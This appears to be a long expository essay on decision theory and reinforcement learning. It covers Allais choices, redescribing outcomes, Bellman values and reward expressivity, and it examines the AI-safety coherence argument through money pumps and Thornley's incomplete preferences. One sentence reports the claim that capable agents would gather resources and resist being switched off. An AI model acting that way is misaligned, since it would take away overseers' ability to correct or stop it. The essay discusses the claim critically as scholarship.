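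Suppose instead that somebody's weights are the chances raised to the power of 1.2, which makes them slightly smaller, and that their utilities are just dollars. The safe option is worth 2,400, and the risky option is worth 0.99^1.2 × 2,400 + 0.33^1.2 × 100, or about 2,398. The 33 tickets are worth about 661 and the 34 tickets about 658. This person makes both of the Allais choices by maximising a quantity that can also be used to predict their choices between other gambles.

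### Adding regret to the outcomes

Another response is to keep expected utility and change how we describe the outcomes. Winning nothing may be worse if you could have had $2,400 for certain, because you would regret your choice. We can then give "$0 after turning down a certain $2,400" a lower utility than plain "$0", and the contradiction disappears.

If we again measure utility in dollars, the risky option is worth $2,409 on average, $9 more than the safe one. The regret occurs on only one ticket in a hundred, so to outweigh that $9 it has to be as bad as losing more than $900. That is a substantial claim about a person, and we could look for signs of such strong regret in their other choices, but we could also assume the regret without checking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that we could use the same strategy on any violation of expected utility theory, by adding whatever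 detail makes the outcomes different.

Some such details should be allowed. The economist Amartya Sen imagined a polite dinner guest who would like an apple but won't take the last one. The guest takes nothing if the basket holds one apple, but takes an apple if it holds two. If the outcomes are just "an apple" and "nothing", the extra apple reverses the guest's ranking, so no utility function fits. But the guest has a sensible reason for both choices, since it would be rude to take an apple only if it were the last one.

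Politeness can also produce a full cycle. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) describes a version in which the guest picks one of two fruits and the host eats the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple over the big one. The choices are consistent once we describe the big apple in that last choice as "the big apple, leaving my friend the small one".

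The philosopher John Broome's example is Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and rather visit Rome than go mountaineering. But if the choice is between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering. Maurice explains that refusing to climb and staying at home would make him look like a coward. So he really has two ways of staying at home, and his ranking runs:

home when only Rome was on offer > Rome > mountaineering > home after refusing to climb.

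This is a perfectly good ranking, and it fits all three choices.

### Does redescription empty the axioms?

Broome thought that Maurice's defence proves too much. The argument appears in the book *Weighing Goods* (1991) and the essay *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). Its target is a view descended from David Hume, who wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. A moderate Humean holds that no preference is irrational on its own, but that some sets of preferences are irrational together, such as those that form a cycle. An extreme Humean holds that even the sets can't be irrational. Following Mamou's reconstruction, the argument runs:

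1. A rational person's preferences are transitive, so they don't form a cycle.
2. Maurice's preferences seem rational, but his preferences among home, Rome and mountaineering form a cycle.
3. We can remove the cycle by dividing "home" into two outcomes.
4. If we may divide outcomes however we like, we can remove any cycle, and transitivity rules nothing out.
5. To stop this, we must either forbid some divisions or require people to be indifferent between some of the divided outcomes.
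6. A moderate Humean can't accept either restriction, because each would condemn a preference on its own.
7. So the moderate Humean has to become an extreme one or stop being a Humean.

We can remove any cycle by describing every option together with the menu it came from, as we did with the three fruits. Each outcome then appears on only one menu, so whatever the choices are, we can give the chosen outcome a utility of 1 and the rejected one 0. For ten holiday destinations, this takes 90 numbers, two for each of the 45 pairs, instead of the ten that were enough when the choices fitted a ranking.

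Transitivity still applies to the new outcomes. Maurice's ranking implies that he prefers "staying at home when Rome was the only alternative" to "going mountaineering". But he can never face that choice, because if he could go mountaineering, Rome would not be the only alternative. Broome therefore distinguished practical preferences, which compare options a person could choose between, from other preferences. If every redescription is allowed, the axioms don't constrain practical preferences at all, and those are the only preferences an observer can test by offering choices.

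### Broome's remedy and a Humean reply

Broome's remedy is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If it's reasonable to mind being rude, the guest's two ways of taking an apple are different outcomes and the guest is consistent. If it isn't reasonable for Maurice to mind looking like a coward, staying at home is a single outcome and his preferences are cyclic. Alternatively, we could count the two ways of staying at home as different outcomes, but say that Maurice is rationally required to be indifferent between them.

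An experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman shows why such a rule is attractive. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will save 200 of them to one with a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. But most prefer the second programme when the first is described as one in which "400 people will die". We could make these preferences consistent by counting "200 saved" and "400 dead" as different outcomes. Broome's rule would forbid this, because it's hard to see how the wording could make it rational to prefer one to the other.

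The drawback of Broome's rule is that somebody has to decide which differences are reasonable to care about, since the axioms don't determine which are. A test that relies on the rule therefore depends on that judgment as well as on how the choices compare with each other. If Maurice fails the test, that may be because we think he is wrong to care about looking like a coward.

Mamou defends moderate Humeanism by denying that it forbids restrictions on which outcomes we count as different. Decision theory starts from a description of the choice and assumes that the description includes everything the person cares about. Maurice is inconsistent if only "home", "Rome" and "mountaineering" matter to him, but not if looking like a coward matters too. He can't claim that both descriptions are complete, but decision theory doesn't determine which one is. Mamou wants a separate theory to settle that,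 and concedes that an argument against Humeanism might still succeed there.

I think this reply saves the axioms from being empty, but only by making them conditional.

An observer can use Maurice's choices to refute a claim about him only after settling what he cares about, and Maurice can answer any failed test by saying that the description of his options left something out.

### Finding out what the outcomes are

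This is awkward for economists who want to define preferences by choices alone. Thoma (*In defence of revealed preference theory*, 2020) accepts that they must appeal to the agent's mind to a limited extent when they say which options the agent is choosing between, but thinks the rest of the theory can be kept. Beck (*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, 2024) is less sympathetic and finds it surprising that the theory has lasted so long despite its critics.

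James Dreier, another philosopher, suggested asking Maurice whether he would prefer going mountaineering or staying at home when only Rome was on offer, a choice he can never face. If he prefers staying at home, his explanation holds up. If he hadn't noticed the cycle, or had noticed it and didn't care, he is irrational. This test lets Maurice care about whatever he likes, as a Humean would want, but it doesn't let him invent a distinction just to escape criticism.

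Mamou objects that Dreier's test checks the wrong comparison in some cases. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but because visiting Rome makes her homesick if she knows she could have stayed at home. She has no special feelings about refusing to climb, and she prefers mountaineering to staying at home in any case. So she fails the test, though her reason seems as good as Maurice's. We could ask her about every such comparison instead, but the list of imaginary choices would soon become very long.

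Mauricette also shows that the three choices can't tell us which outcome to divide. Her ranking divides Rome, and Maurice's divides home. A third person might divide mountaineering, because they would spend the whole climb wishing they had gone to Rome. All three make identical choices between pairs, but their reasons lead to different predictions if we offer all three holidays at once:

| What the person minds | Ranking when all three are on offer | Choice |
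|---|---|---|
| Staying at home after refusing to climb | Rome, mountaineering, home | Rome |
| Visiting Rome when they could have stayed at home | Mountaineering, home, Rome | Mountaineering |
| Climbing when they could have gone to Rome | Home, Rome, mountaineering | Home |

If Maurice stays at home when he could have had either of the other holidays, his story about cowardice is wrong. He could keep the story by adding that looking like a coward doesn't bother him when Rome is also on offer, but his choice would support the amended story only if he said this before we offered him the three holidays.

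## How are utility, reward and the value function related?

When an agent acts over many steps, the return serves as utility because it scores the whole course of events. The reward at each step is what that step adds to the score, and the value function is the expected return from that step on.

### Markov decision processes

Computer scientists usually define these quantities for a Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, introduces this model of choice over time. We need five ingredients:

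- the states, with s standing for any one of them;
- the actions, with a standing for any one of them;
- P(s′ | s, a), the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′ at the next step;
- R(s, a, s′), the reward for that step;
- γ, the discount, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay.

"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the description of the state, which has to include everything about the past that affects the future. If a robot's motor works badly when hot, the motor's temperature has to be part of the state.

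The return adds up the discounted rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if two steps later. The discounted sum stays finite even if the agent runs forever, as long as γ is below 1 and the rewards have an upper and lower limit.

The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if it takes action a first and acts as well as possible afterwards. The Bellman equation connects the two by splitting the return into the next reward and everything after it:

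Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], summed over all next states s′

V(s) = the highest Q(s, a) among the actions available in s.

We can also define the value of a state under a particular policy, good or bad. The equation is the same, except that it uses the policy's action instead of the best one.

### A delivery robot

Suppose that a delivery robot is either charged or low on charge, and that its discount is 0.9. When charged, it delivers a parcel, which earns a reward of 1 and leaves it low. When low, it can idle, which earns 0.2 and leaves it low, or recharge, which takes one step and earns nothing. (Sutton and Barto have a more complicated robot that collects drink cans and loses 3 points if somebody has to rescue it with a flat battery.)

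The Bellman equation gives one line for each state:

V(charged) = 1 + 0.9 × V(low)

V(low) = the higher of 0.2 + 0.9 × V(low) and 0 + 0.9 × V(charged).

If recharging is better, then V(low) = 0.9 × V(charged), and putting this into the first line gives V(charged) = 1 + 0.81 × V(charged). So V(charged) = 1/0.19, or about 5.26, and V(low) is about 4.74. To check that recharging is better, we work out what the robot would get by idling for one step and then acting well.

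| State | Action | Reward now | Next state | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charged | Deliver | 1 | Low | 5.26 |
| Low | Recharge | 0 | Charged | 4.74 |
| Low | Idle | 0.2 | Low | 4.46 |

Recharging is better, so the guess was right. Adding up the discounted rewards directly gives the same answer. A charged robot earns 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … is also 1/0.19.

The robot never receives a reward while it is low, but the low state still has a value of 4.74 because the next delivery is only a step away. Reaching the charged state also earns no reward, but it is worthwhile because the robot can deliver from there. A robot that always took the largest immediate reward would idle for ever, and the value of the low state would then be only 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2.

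The best action also depends on how far ahead the robot looks. With one step left, idling would be best, since it earns 0.2 and recharging earns nothing. With two steps left, recharging and then delivering is worth 0.9, while idling twice is worth 0.38. A program can find the values by working back like this, one step at a time. For the charged state it gets 1, then 1.18, then 1.81, and the numbers eventually settle at 5.26.

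We can now see how values fit with utility over the whole history. After its first delivery, the robot has already earned 1 and expects a further 0.9 × 4.74, which again makes 5.26. Nothing it does now can change the 1. So it maximises the return over the whole history by maximising the value from here on, and it can forget what it has earned. (Moving the charger further away would lower both values without changing any reward.)

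Confusing reward with value can lead to a badly designed machine. In chess, capturing the opponent's queen is usually valuable because it helps you win. But Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program only for winning, since a program that also earned rewards for captures might learn to take pieces even when doing so loses the game.

### The value function as a cache

Two equations were enough for the robot, but a large problem can have millions of states. Programs therefore store each value they compute in a cache, so that they don't have to compute it again. John Wentworth (2024) uses such a cache in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* to explain what it means for an agent to be coherent.

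Suppose a program stores the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. If we find 3, 5 and 11 in a row, we can tell that at least one of them is wrong without looking at the rest of the sequence.

Wentworth then describes a game. The player starts with a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it. On each turn there are four operations:

- double the number if it is a multiple of 5, and otherwise leave it alone;
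- add 2;
- subtract 1;
- halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1.

An operation does nothing if it would take the number out of range. Only the final number earns points. From 23, the four operations lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70, so the value of 23 has to equal the highest of the values that those four numbers have a turn later. Here are the values for two players, one who wants a high final number and one who wants a low one:

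| | Points = final number | Points = minus the final number |
|---|---|---|
| 23 with one turn left | 70 | −22 |
| 25 with one turn left | 76 | −24 |
| 22 with one turn left | 24 | −11 |
| 70 with one turn left | 72 | −35 |
| 23 with two turns left | 76 | −11 |

In both columns, the bottom entry equals the highest of the four entries above it. The players want opposite things, but the rules of the game impose the same condition on both their caches. If the bottom entry in the first column were 80, we could tell that something was wrong without knowing how the game awards points.

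We couldn't tell which of the five entries was wrong from those five alone. But if the final scores are right, the wrong entry nearest the end of the game always violates its own condition, because all the entries it depends on are correct. If somebody changed the final scores and recomputed everything else, every condition would hold, and the cache would be correct for a different goal.

According to Wentworth, people also have something like this cache, and others can change what is stored in it. For example, somebody tells you that broccoli is healthy, and you start to value it. You may also pick up the idea that spreading some message is very important, and then spread it even though this does nothing for your ultimate goals.

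A system whose value function breaks these conditions may still maximise a utility function over final outcomes, so Wentworth's conclusion that no such system does is slightly too strong. Adding 10 to every entry for the sixth turn would break the conditions linking that turn to the fifth and the seventh. But the player only compares entries for the same turn, so they would make the same moves as before. A broken condition shows that the numbers are not correct values for any final scores, but the choices may still be optimal.

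### Any value function fits some reward

The check also works only if all the points come at the end. If the player might earn points along the way, and we don't know how many, then every set of values passes. Wentworth showed this in reply to a reader who asked what was special about the distant future.

We start with any values we like and solve the Bellman equation for the reward. In a problem without chance, and with a reward that depends only on the state, the equation is V(s) = r(s) + γ × (the highest V(s′) the agent can reach). So we set

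r(s) = V(s) − γ × (the highest V(s′) the agent can reach).

(Wentworth lets the rewards change over time, which takes care of the discount. His formula also has the two terms the wrong way round.)

For example, suppose we give the delivery robot nonsensical values of 2 when charged and 7 when low. From the charged state it can only become low, so the reward for being charged has to be 2 − 0.9 × 7 = −4.3. From the low state the best it can do is stay there, so the reward for being low is 7 − 0.9 × 7 = 0.7. With these rewards, a robot that is low should idle for ever, and its discounted rewards, 0.7 + 0.63 + 0.567 + …, add up to 7.

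The Bellman equation therefore constrains an agent's values only once we have fixed the rewards, just as a cycle of choices is a contradiction only once we have fixed the outcomes. Wentworth responds by setting aside rewards along the way. He regards coherence as interesting only for long-term planning, because short-term utilities can describe even a rock's behaviour. A commenter objected that this leaves out a lot of ordinary motivation. For example, Bob may want to get out of debt eventually and also to act honourably at every step. His second aim is still a real motive, even though it isn't about a distant outcome.

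### The reward hypothesis

In 2004, Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by a goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, that an agent receives over time. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that whether this is true depends on what we mean by goals and purposes.

If a goal is just one policy that picks a definite action in each state, the hypothesis is true. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, use almost the same reward as Shah, with −1 instead of 0 for each action that doesn't match the policy. (Krueger's objection about agents that can end the episode applies here too.)

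If a goal is a utility function over finite histories, the hypothesis is still true, provided the reward can depend on everything that has happened so far. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, define the reward for a step as the change it makes to the utility:

r(step, after history h) = U(h followed by the step) − U(h).

These rewards add up to the utility of the full history minus the utility of the empty history, because the intermediate terms cancel. Dewey's function, for instance, becomes a reward of −1 when the agent first departs from its policy and 0 at every other step.

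In general, though, such a reward requires a complete memory of the past. Reinforcement learning normally uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step, and not every utility function can be broken down into these. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh identified which utility functions can be, for preferences that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

Their first condition is memorylessness: how the agent reached a state makes no difference to how it ranks the possible futures from there. Suppose the same step comes before each of those futures. The agent then ranks the futures in the same order with the step as without it. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, two utility functions that represent the same ranking of lotteries can differ only in their zero point and unit. So the step can only shift and stretch the utilities of what follows:

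U(step, then the rest) = r(step) + m(step) × U(the rest), where m is positive.

The shift r is a reward. The multiplier m does the job of a discount, except that it can vary from step to step and can be greater than 1. We get the ordinary discounted return if m is the same γ everywhere. Stronger conditions give simpler utility functions:

| What the agent's preferences require | Utility of a history | Example |
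|---|---|---|
| The past doesn't affect the ranking of futures | Rewards with multipliers | A board game in which one square doubles all later points |
| Each part of a history counts separately | Plain sum of rewards | The number of parcels delivered |
| Only the start and end states matter | φ(end) − φ(start), for some function φ of states | Chess |

Gymnastics doesn't belong in the last row, because the judges score the whole performance and not just where the gymnast ends up.

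Bowling and colleagues reach a similar result through a condition about delay. Suppose a coin toss will give you either a wonderful week or a dull one, and you must choose in advance which of them would come after an hour's queue. If you don't discount, you shouldn't care which you choose, since both are equally likely. If you discount what follows the queue, you should choose the dull week. The condition is that putting a step in front of two histories must multiply the difference in their utilities by a discount between 0 and 1 that depends only on the step. Markov rewards can represent exactly the preferences that satisfy this condition and the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, if each step may have its own discount.

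### A task that no Markov reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes simple tasks outside this class. One has two states and two actions, and the agent has to take a different action in each state. For example, suppose a robot paints the front door of a house and then the back door, each either red or blue. The owner wants the doors to be different colours but doesn't mind which is which. The state is just the door the robot is standing at.

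The return is the reward for the front door's colour plus the discounted reward for the back door's colour. Writing the front door first, we have

G(red, blue) + G(blue, red) = G(red, red) + G(blue, blue),

because each side contains the reward for each colour at each door exactly once. If both of the owner's acceptable results scored higher than both of the others, the left side would be larger than the right, which is impossible. So no Markov reward makes the robot paint the doors different colours while leaving it free to choose which is which. The same problem arises if a robot on a grid may go in any direction it likes but must always keep to the same one.

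A utility function over histories can represent the door task by assigning 1 if the colours differ and 0 if they match. A Markov reward fails because the right colour for the back door depends on the front door's colour, which the state doesn't record. If we add that colour to the state, a reward of 1 for painting the back door differently works. So whether a task has a Markov reward depends on how finely we describe the states, much as the consistency of Maurice's choices depended on how finely we described staying at home. The owner could also look at both doors and give the reward, but the robot would still have to remember the first colour to be sure of earning it.

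The equation also shows why reward can express another task only in part. Suppose the owner wants at least one red door. A reward of 1 for each red door ranks all three acceptable results above two blue doors, but it also ranks two red doors above one. If the owner is indifferent between the acceptable results, their returns must be equal, and the equation then implies that two blue doors have the same return.

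Abel and colleagues also give a fast method for finding a suitable reward or showing that none exists. A policy's expected return is the sum of each reward multiplied by the expected, discounted number of times the policy collects it. The requirement that one policy beat another is therefore a linear inequality in the rewards, and standard software can solve a set of these inequalities. The method only has to compare the acceptable policies with each other and with the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state.

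The experiments used 200 random tasks for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward. The share of tasks with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, although this trend may depend on the environments used. A task can also have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so a designer may need to know where the agent will operate.

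In another of their examples, which is less worrying, a task requires a particular action in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can favour a policy that takes this action over one that differs only in that state, because both produce the same history. Bowling and colleagues assume that policies with the same histories are equally good, so they don't count this task as a goal. That seems reasonable if goals concern what happens, but someone who cares what the agent would have done will disagree.

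### Goals that break the utility axioms

Adding information to the state doesn't always help. Suppose a driverless taxi should be as fast as possible while keeping its overall chance of a collision at or below 1 per cent. The fast route has a 2 per cent chance of a collision and the slow route has none, so the taxi prefers the slow route. But choosing between the routes by tossing a coin has a 1 per cent chance, which is allowed, and is faster on average than the slow route, so the taxi prefers the coin toss to the slow route.

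This violates independence, which requires that if the taxi prefers slow to fast, it also prefers slow for certain to an even chance of slow and fast. No utility function over histories can represent the taxi's preferences, however detailed the histories are, so no reward can either. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that such constraints can also violate continuity. Replacing the limit with a fixed penalty for each collision would satisfy the axioms, but the taxi would then accept a higher chance of a collision whenever that saved enough time.

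Aversion to risk can also make an agent's best choice depend on rewards it has already received. In a case that Bowling and colleagues discuss, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of its first reward, its total is always 1. An agent that scores a policy by subtracting more than twice the variance from the mean does better with the second policy. It must therefore remember its first reward, whereas the delivery robot could safely forget its past rewards. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) studies risk-sensitive tasks like this one and tasks with several objectives as separate classes.

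Other goals don't fit on a single scale. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to rule out goals whose parts can't be compared, as some people think justice and mercy can't. Someone who wouldn't accept any risk of death for ten dollars puts survival strictly ahead of money. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for goals with strict priorities like this, which need more than one number at each step. I think these cases show what the reward hypothesis assumes more than they refute it. Someone who thinks every real goal satisfies the hypothesis's axioms can say that the taxi's instructions were badly thought out.

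### AIXI with a utility function

Another option is to keep expected utility and give up rewards, as Wyeth and Hutter did in December 2025. They started from AIXI, a reward-maximising agent that Hutter had proposed in 2000. Roughly, AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and follows the policy with the highest expected return. Wyeth and Hutter replaced the return with a utility function over histories, so nothing has to be Markov and the agent's observations no longer need to include a reward.

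The utility function must be continuous, which means that a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility to any precision we like. The discounted return is continuous because distant rewards count for so little. Without continuity, there may be no optimal policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t earns 1 − 1/t, with no discounting. Pressing at step 10 earns 0.9 and pressing at step 100 earns 0.99. Waiting one more step before pressing always earns more, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

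We also have to decide what a history is worth if it stops early, for example because the agent dies. The standard value function counts the rewards up to that point, as if death were followed by a reward of 0 for ever. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action earns 1 at each step. A risky action earns 2 but has a 50 per cent chance of ending the history before the agent receives the reward. The first step's reward is multiplied by 1/2, the second's by 1/4, and so on. Always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe action.

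Scoring death as 0 can make dying too attractive when the other rewards are negative. Sutton and Barto mention that a robot learning to escape from a maze is often given −1 for every step until it gets out. With that reward, dying at once would be as good as finding the exit. A utility function over histories can give an early death any number the designer chooses.

It isn't even clear that AIXI should expect to die. Some of the programs it considers stop making predictions after a while, which may only mean that they are poor models of the world. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating what happens next as unknown and assuming the worst. If the lowest possible reward is 0, this gives the same answer as the standard value function. In the example with the risky action, the lowest reward is 1, so the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 at every step. This raises the value of always taking the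 risk from 2/3 to 4/3, and the agent takes it.

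## Must an agent that avoids pointless losses maximise utility?

Wyeth and Hutter's agent maximises a utility function because they defined it that way. Many writers on AI safety have argued that any sufficiently capable agent would end up maximising one, however its designers built it, because an agent that doesn't will throw away things it wants. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

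1. An agent whose choices fit no utility function will sometimes follow a dominated strategy. This means that another available strategy would do better in some way the agent cares about, and worse in none.
2. Sufficiently capable agents won't follow dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently capable agents will choose as if they maximised expected utility.

This is usually called the coherence argument. People who use it often add that such agents would pursue goals, gather resources and resist being switched off.

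### Paying to go round in circles

The usual argument for the first premise is a money pump. Suppose the program with cyclic preferences, which prefers apple to banana, banana to cherry, and cherry to apple, will pay a penny to swap any fruit for one it prefers. It starts with an apple, and a trader makes it three offers.

| Offer | Fruit afterwards | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| A cherry for the apple and 1p | Cherry | 1p |
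| A banana for the cherry and 1p | Banana | 2p |
| An apple for the banana and 1p | Apple | 3p |

The program accepts each offer because it prefers the new fruit. It ends up with an apple again and 3p less, and the trader can repeat the offers until the money runs out. This is a loss only if the program has a use for its pennies. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) deals with this by supposing that money can buy more fruit, which the program wants.

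The agent can lose out even if nobody is trying to exploit it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019) repeats an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro about someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. This person will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. Any of the six possible rankings of the three cities would end the rides, so the argument gives no reason to prefer one city to another.

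A program that looks ahead can escape the simplest pump. Suppose it knows about all three offers and knows that the trader will make each one only if the program accepted the one before. It can work out that if it holds the banana, it will pay to swap it for the apple. Swapping the cherry for the banana would therefore leave it with the apple, and it prefers the cherry. So it pays 1p for the cherry and stops there, with a fruit it likes better than the one it started with.

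But the trader can catch this program too, with a different set of offers:

1. The program can buy an apple for 1p.
2. If it refuses, it can have a banana for nothing.
3. If it refuses again, it can have either an apple or a cherry for nothing.

At the last stage the program would take the cherry. Refusing the banana at the second stage would therefore get it a cherry, so it would take the banana. Refusing the apple at the first stage would get it a banana, so it pays 1p for the apple. It could have waited and had an apple for nothing, but only by taking the apple over the cherry at the last stage, against its preferences. In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives money pumps for all four of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, aimed at agents who know every offer in advance.

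Paying to end up where you started isn't always a mistake. Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't tricked them, because they wanted to spend time in Paris. The program with the fruit could likewise be paying 3p for an enjoyable round of trading. To call its choices a loss, we have to assume that it cares only about the fruit and the money.

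### What the theorems prove

Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objected that the first premise has no proof. People who use the coherence argument often cite "coherence theorems" for this premise, but Thornley went through these theorems and found that none of them states it.

| Theorem | Conclusion | Why it doesn't establish the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy the four axioms | Nothing about losses |
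| Savage | Much the same, but with probabilities derived from the agent's preferences | Nothing about losses |
| Dutch book theorems | A set of bets can guarantee someone a loss if and only if their degrees of belief break certain rules | About beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | About beliefs, not preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A strategy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, all above zero | Assumes complete and transitive preferences |

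A Dutch book is a money pump for beliefs. If somebody thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain and also a 60 per cent chance of no rain, they should be willing to pay 60p for a bet that pays £1 if it rains and another 60p for a bet that pays £1 if it doesn't. Together the bets cost £1.20 and return £1 whether or not it rains. This loss is a good reason to fix their beliefs about the weather, but doing so wouldn't stop them from preferring the three fruits in a cycle.

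The complete class theorem comes closest to the premise, but it assumes completeness, meaning that the agent can rank any two options. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms also assume it. So the coherence argument needs a separate reason to think that capable agents have complete preferences.

### An egg, an album and a dollar

Thornley argues that an agent can have incomplete preferences even if it always has to choose. It can lack a preference between two options because it is indifferent, or because it has a gap in its preferences. Suppose you have no preference between two pots that each contain ten dollar bills. If somebody adds a dollar to one of them, you will prefer that pot, so you were indifferent before. Now suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. An extra dollar with the egg might well make no difference. In that case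 you have a gap in your preferences, because if you had been indifferent, the dollar would have made you prefer the egg.

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for agents with gaps. You have the egg and a dollar, and a trader offers you the album for both. You don't prefer what you have to the album, so you might accept. The trader then offers you only the egg for the album. You have no preference here either, so you might accept again. You now have the egg and have lost a dollar.

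Unlike the program with the fruit, you could have avoided this loss without going against any of your preferences. Thornley proposes never taking an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. Once you have given up the egg and the dollar, this rule forbids you to take the egg alone, so you keep the album. That doesn't go against your preferences, because you have none between the album and the egg.

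It is less obvious that the rule can never conflict with your preferences in other cases, but Thornley proves this for an agent that knows what offers are coming, can predict its own later choices, and has transitive preferences wherever it has any. Suppose you turn down A and then have to choose between B and C. If B is worse than A, the rule requires you to take C. This conflicts with your preferences only if you prefer B to C. But then C is also worse than A, because your preferences are transitive. You would have foreseen that both later options were worse than A, and taken A.

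We can now check that somebody who follows this rule doesn't maximise any utility function over the three options. On one occasion they swap the egg and the dollar for the album. On another they start with the album and swap it for the egg alone. If they are maximising utility, then

U(album) ≥ U(egg and dollar) and U(egg) ≥ U(album), so U(egg) ≥ U(egg and dollar).

But they would also take a free dollar, so U(egg and dollar) must be greater than U(egg). No utility function over the options can satisfy all of these conditions, and yet they haven't followed a dominated strategy on either occasion. This makes the first premise false, at least if outcomes are goods. (If outcomes are whole histories, every policy fits some utility function and the premise is true but empty.)

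### Are gaps a good idea?

Some of Thornley's readers replied that it is reasonable to expect a capable agent to have complete preferences. One asked for a concrete case of a highly intelligent and economically useful system with gaps in its preferences, and Thornley answered that one was in progress. Chess programs are a partial example, because they play far better than any person without ranking anything away from the board. But they do rank positions on the board, so they don't show that an agent can do well when it can't compare the options it faces.

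Another reader questioned Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem. Thornley replied that the premise is false whatever we call the theorems.

A better objection is that the rule can be costly for an agent that doesn't know what is coming. In the discussion of *Let's look for coherence theorems*, which tries to settle whether the premise is true, a commenter imagines a woman who turns down her first suitor. All the later suitors turn out to be worse than the first, so the rule forbids her to marry any of them, and she stays single. If she would rather have married one of them, the rule has made her worse off. (If she can't compare being single with being married, she hasn't followed a dominated strategy, as the commenter points out.)

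Thornley's proof doesn't cover this case, because the woman didn't know who would propose to her later. Thornley thinks losses like hers may come from ignorance, so they don't show that anything is wrong with the agent's preferences. This seems right, but real agents rarely know all their future options, so they would need a more flexible rule, such as one the woman could stop following once every remaining option is worse than the first suitor.

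*Let's look for coherence theorems* adds that Thornley's rule was designed for situations in which you always hold something you could keep until the end. Most games aren't like that, so the paper looks for an answer that would cover games in general.

### Betting on a whole number

The notion of dominance makes the premise precise. The player doesn't know some facts about the game, such as how the dice will land. One strategy dominates another if its outcome is at least as good whatever those facts are, and better in at least one case. A strategy maximises utility if it has the highest expected utility for some probabilities of the unknown facts and some utilities that respect the player's preferences. The conjecture is that every strategy either maximises utility or is dominated.

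A simple game is a counterexample to the claim that an agent that avoids pointless losses must maximise utility. A whole number is hidden, and you can either name a number or refuse to play. You lose something if you name the hidden number, win a prize if you name any other, and neither lose nor win if you refuse.

No strategy dominates refusing, because any number you name might be the hidden one, and then you would have done better to refuse. But refusing doesn't maximise expected utility, whatever probabilities and utilities you assign. Suppose losing is a million times as bad as winning is good. Playing still has higher expected utility than refusing if you can name a number with less than a 1 in 1,000,001 chance of being the hidden one. There must be such a number among the first 1,000,002, since otherwise their chances would add up to more than 1. However bad losing is, the same reasoning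 applies to a long enough list of numbers.

The example depends on having infinitely many numbers. If the hidden number were equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10, refusing would be sensible when losing is a million times as bad as winning is good. The author thinks the conjecture holds, by the complete class theorem, for games in which only the first move matters. The player would need a finite list of moves, since otherwise they could name the number on the first move. The author doesn't know whether the conjecture holds for games with a fixed maximum number of turns.

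One reader thought the definition of dominance was too strict, because someone who turns down every good bet just because it might lose is surely making a mistake. But we can't call a bet good without knowing its odds and how much the player cares about the outcomes, and as the author replied, the odds are part of what the theorem is supposed to derive. This is a problem for any version of the coherence argument. If a pointless loss means following a dominated strategy, some agents avoid it without maximising utility, but if we also count turning down bets with high expected utility, we have assumed the conclusion.

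### When utility attaches only to the end

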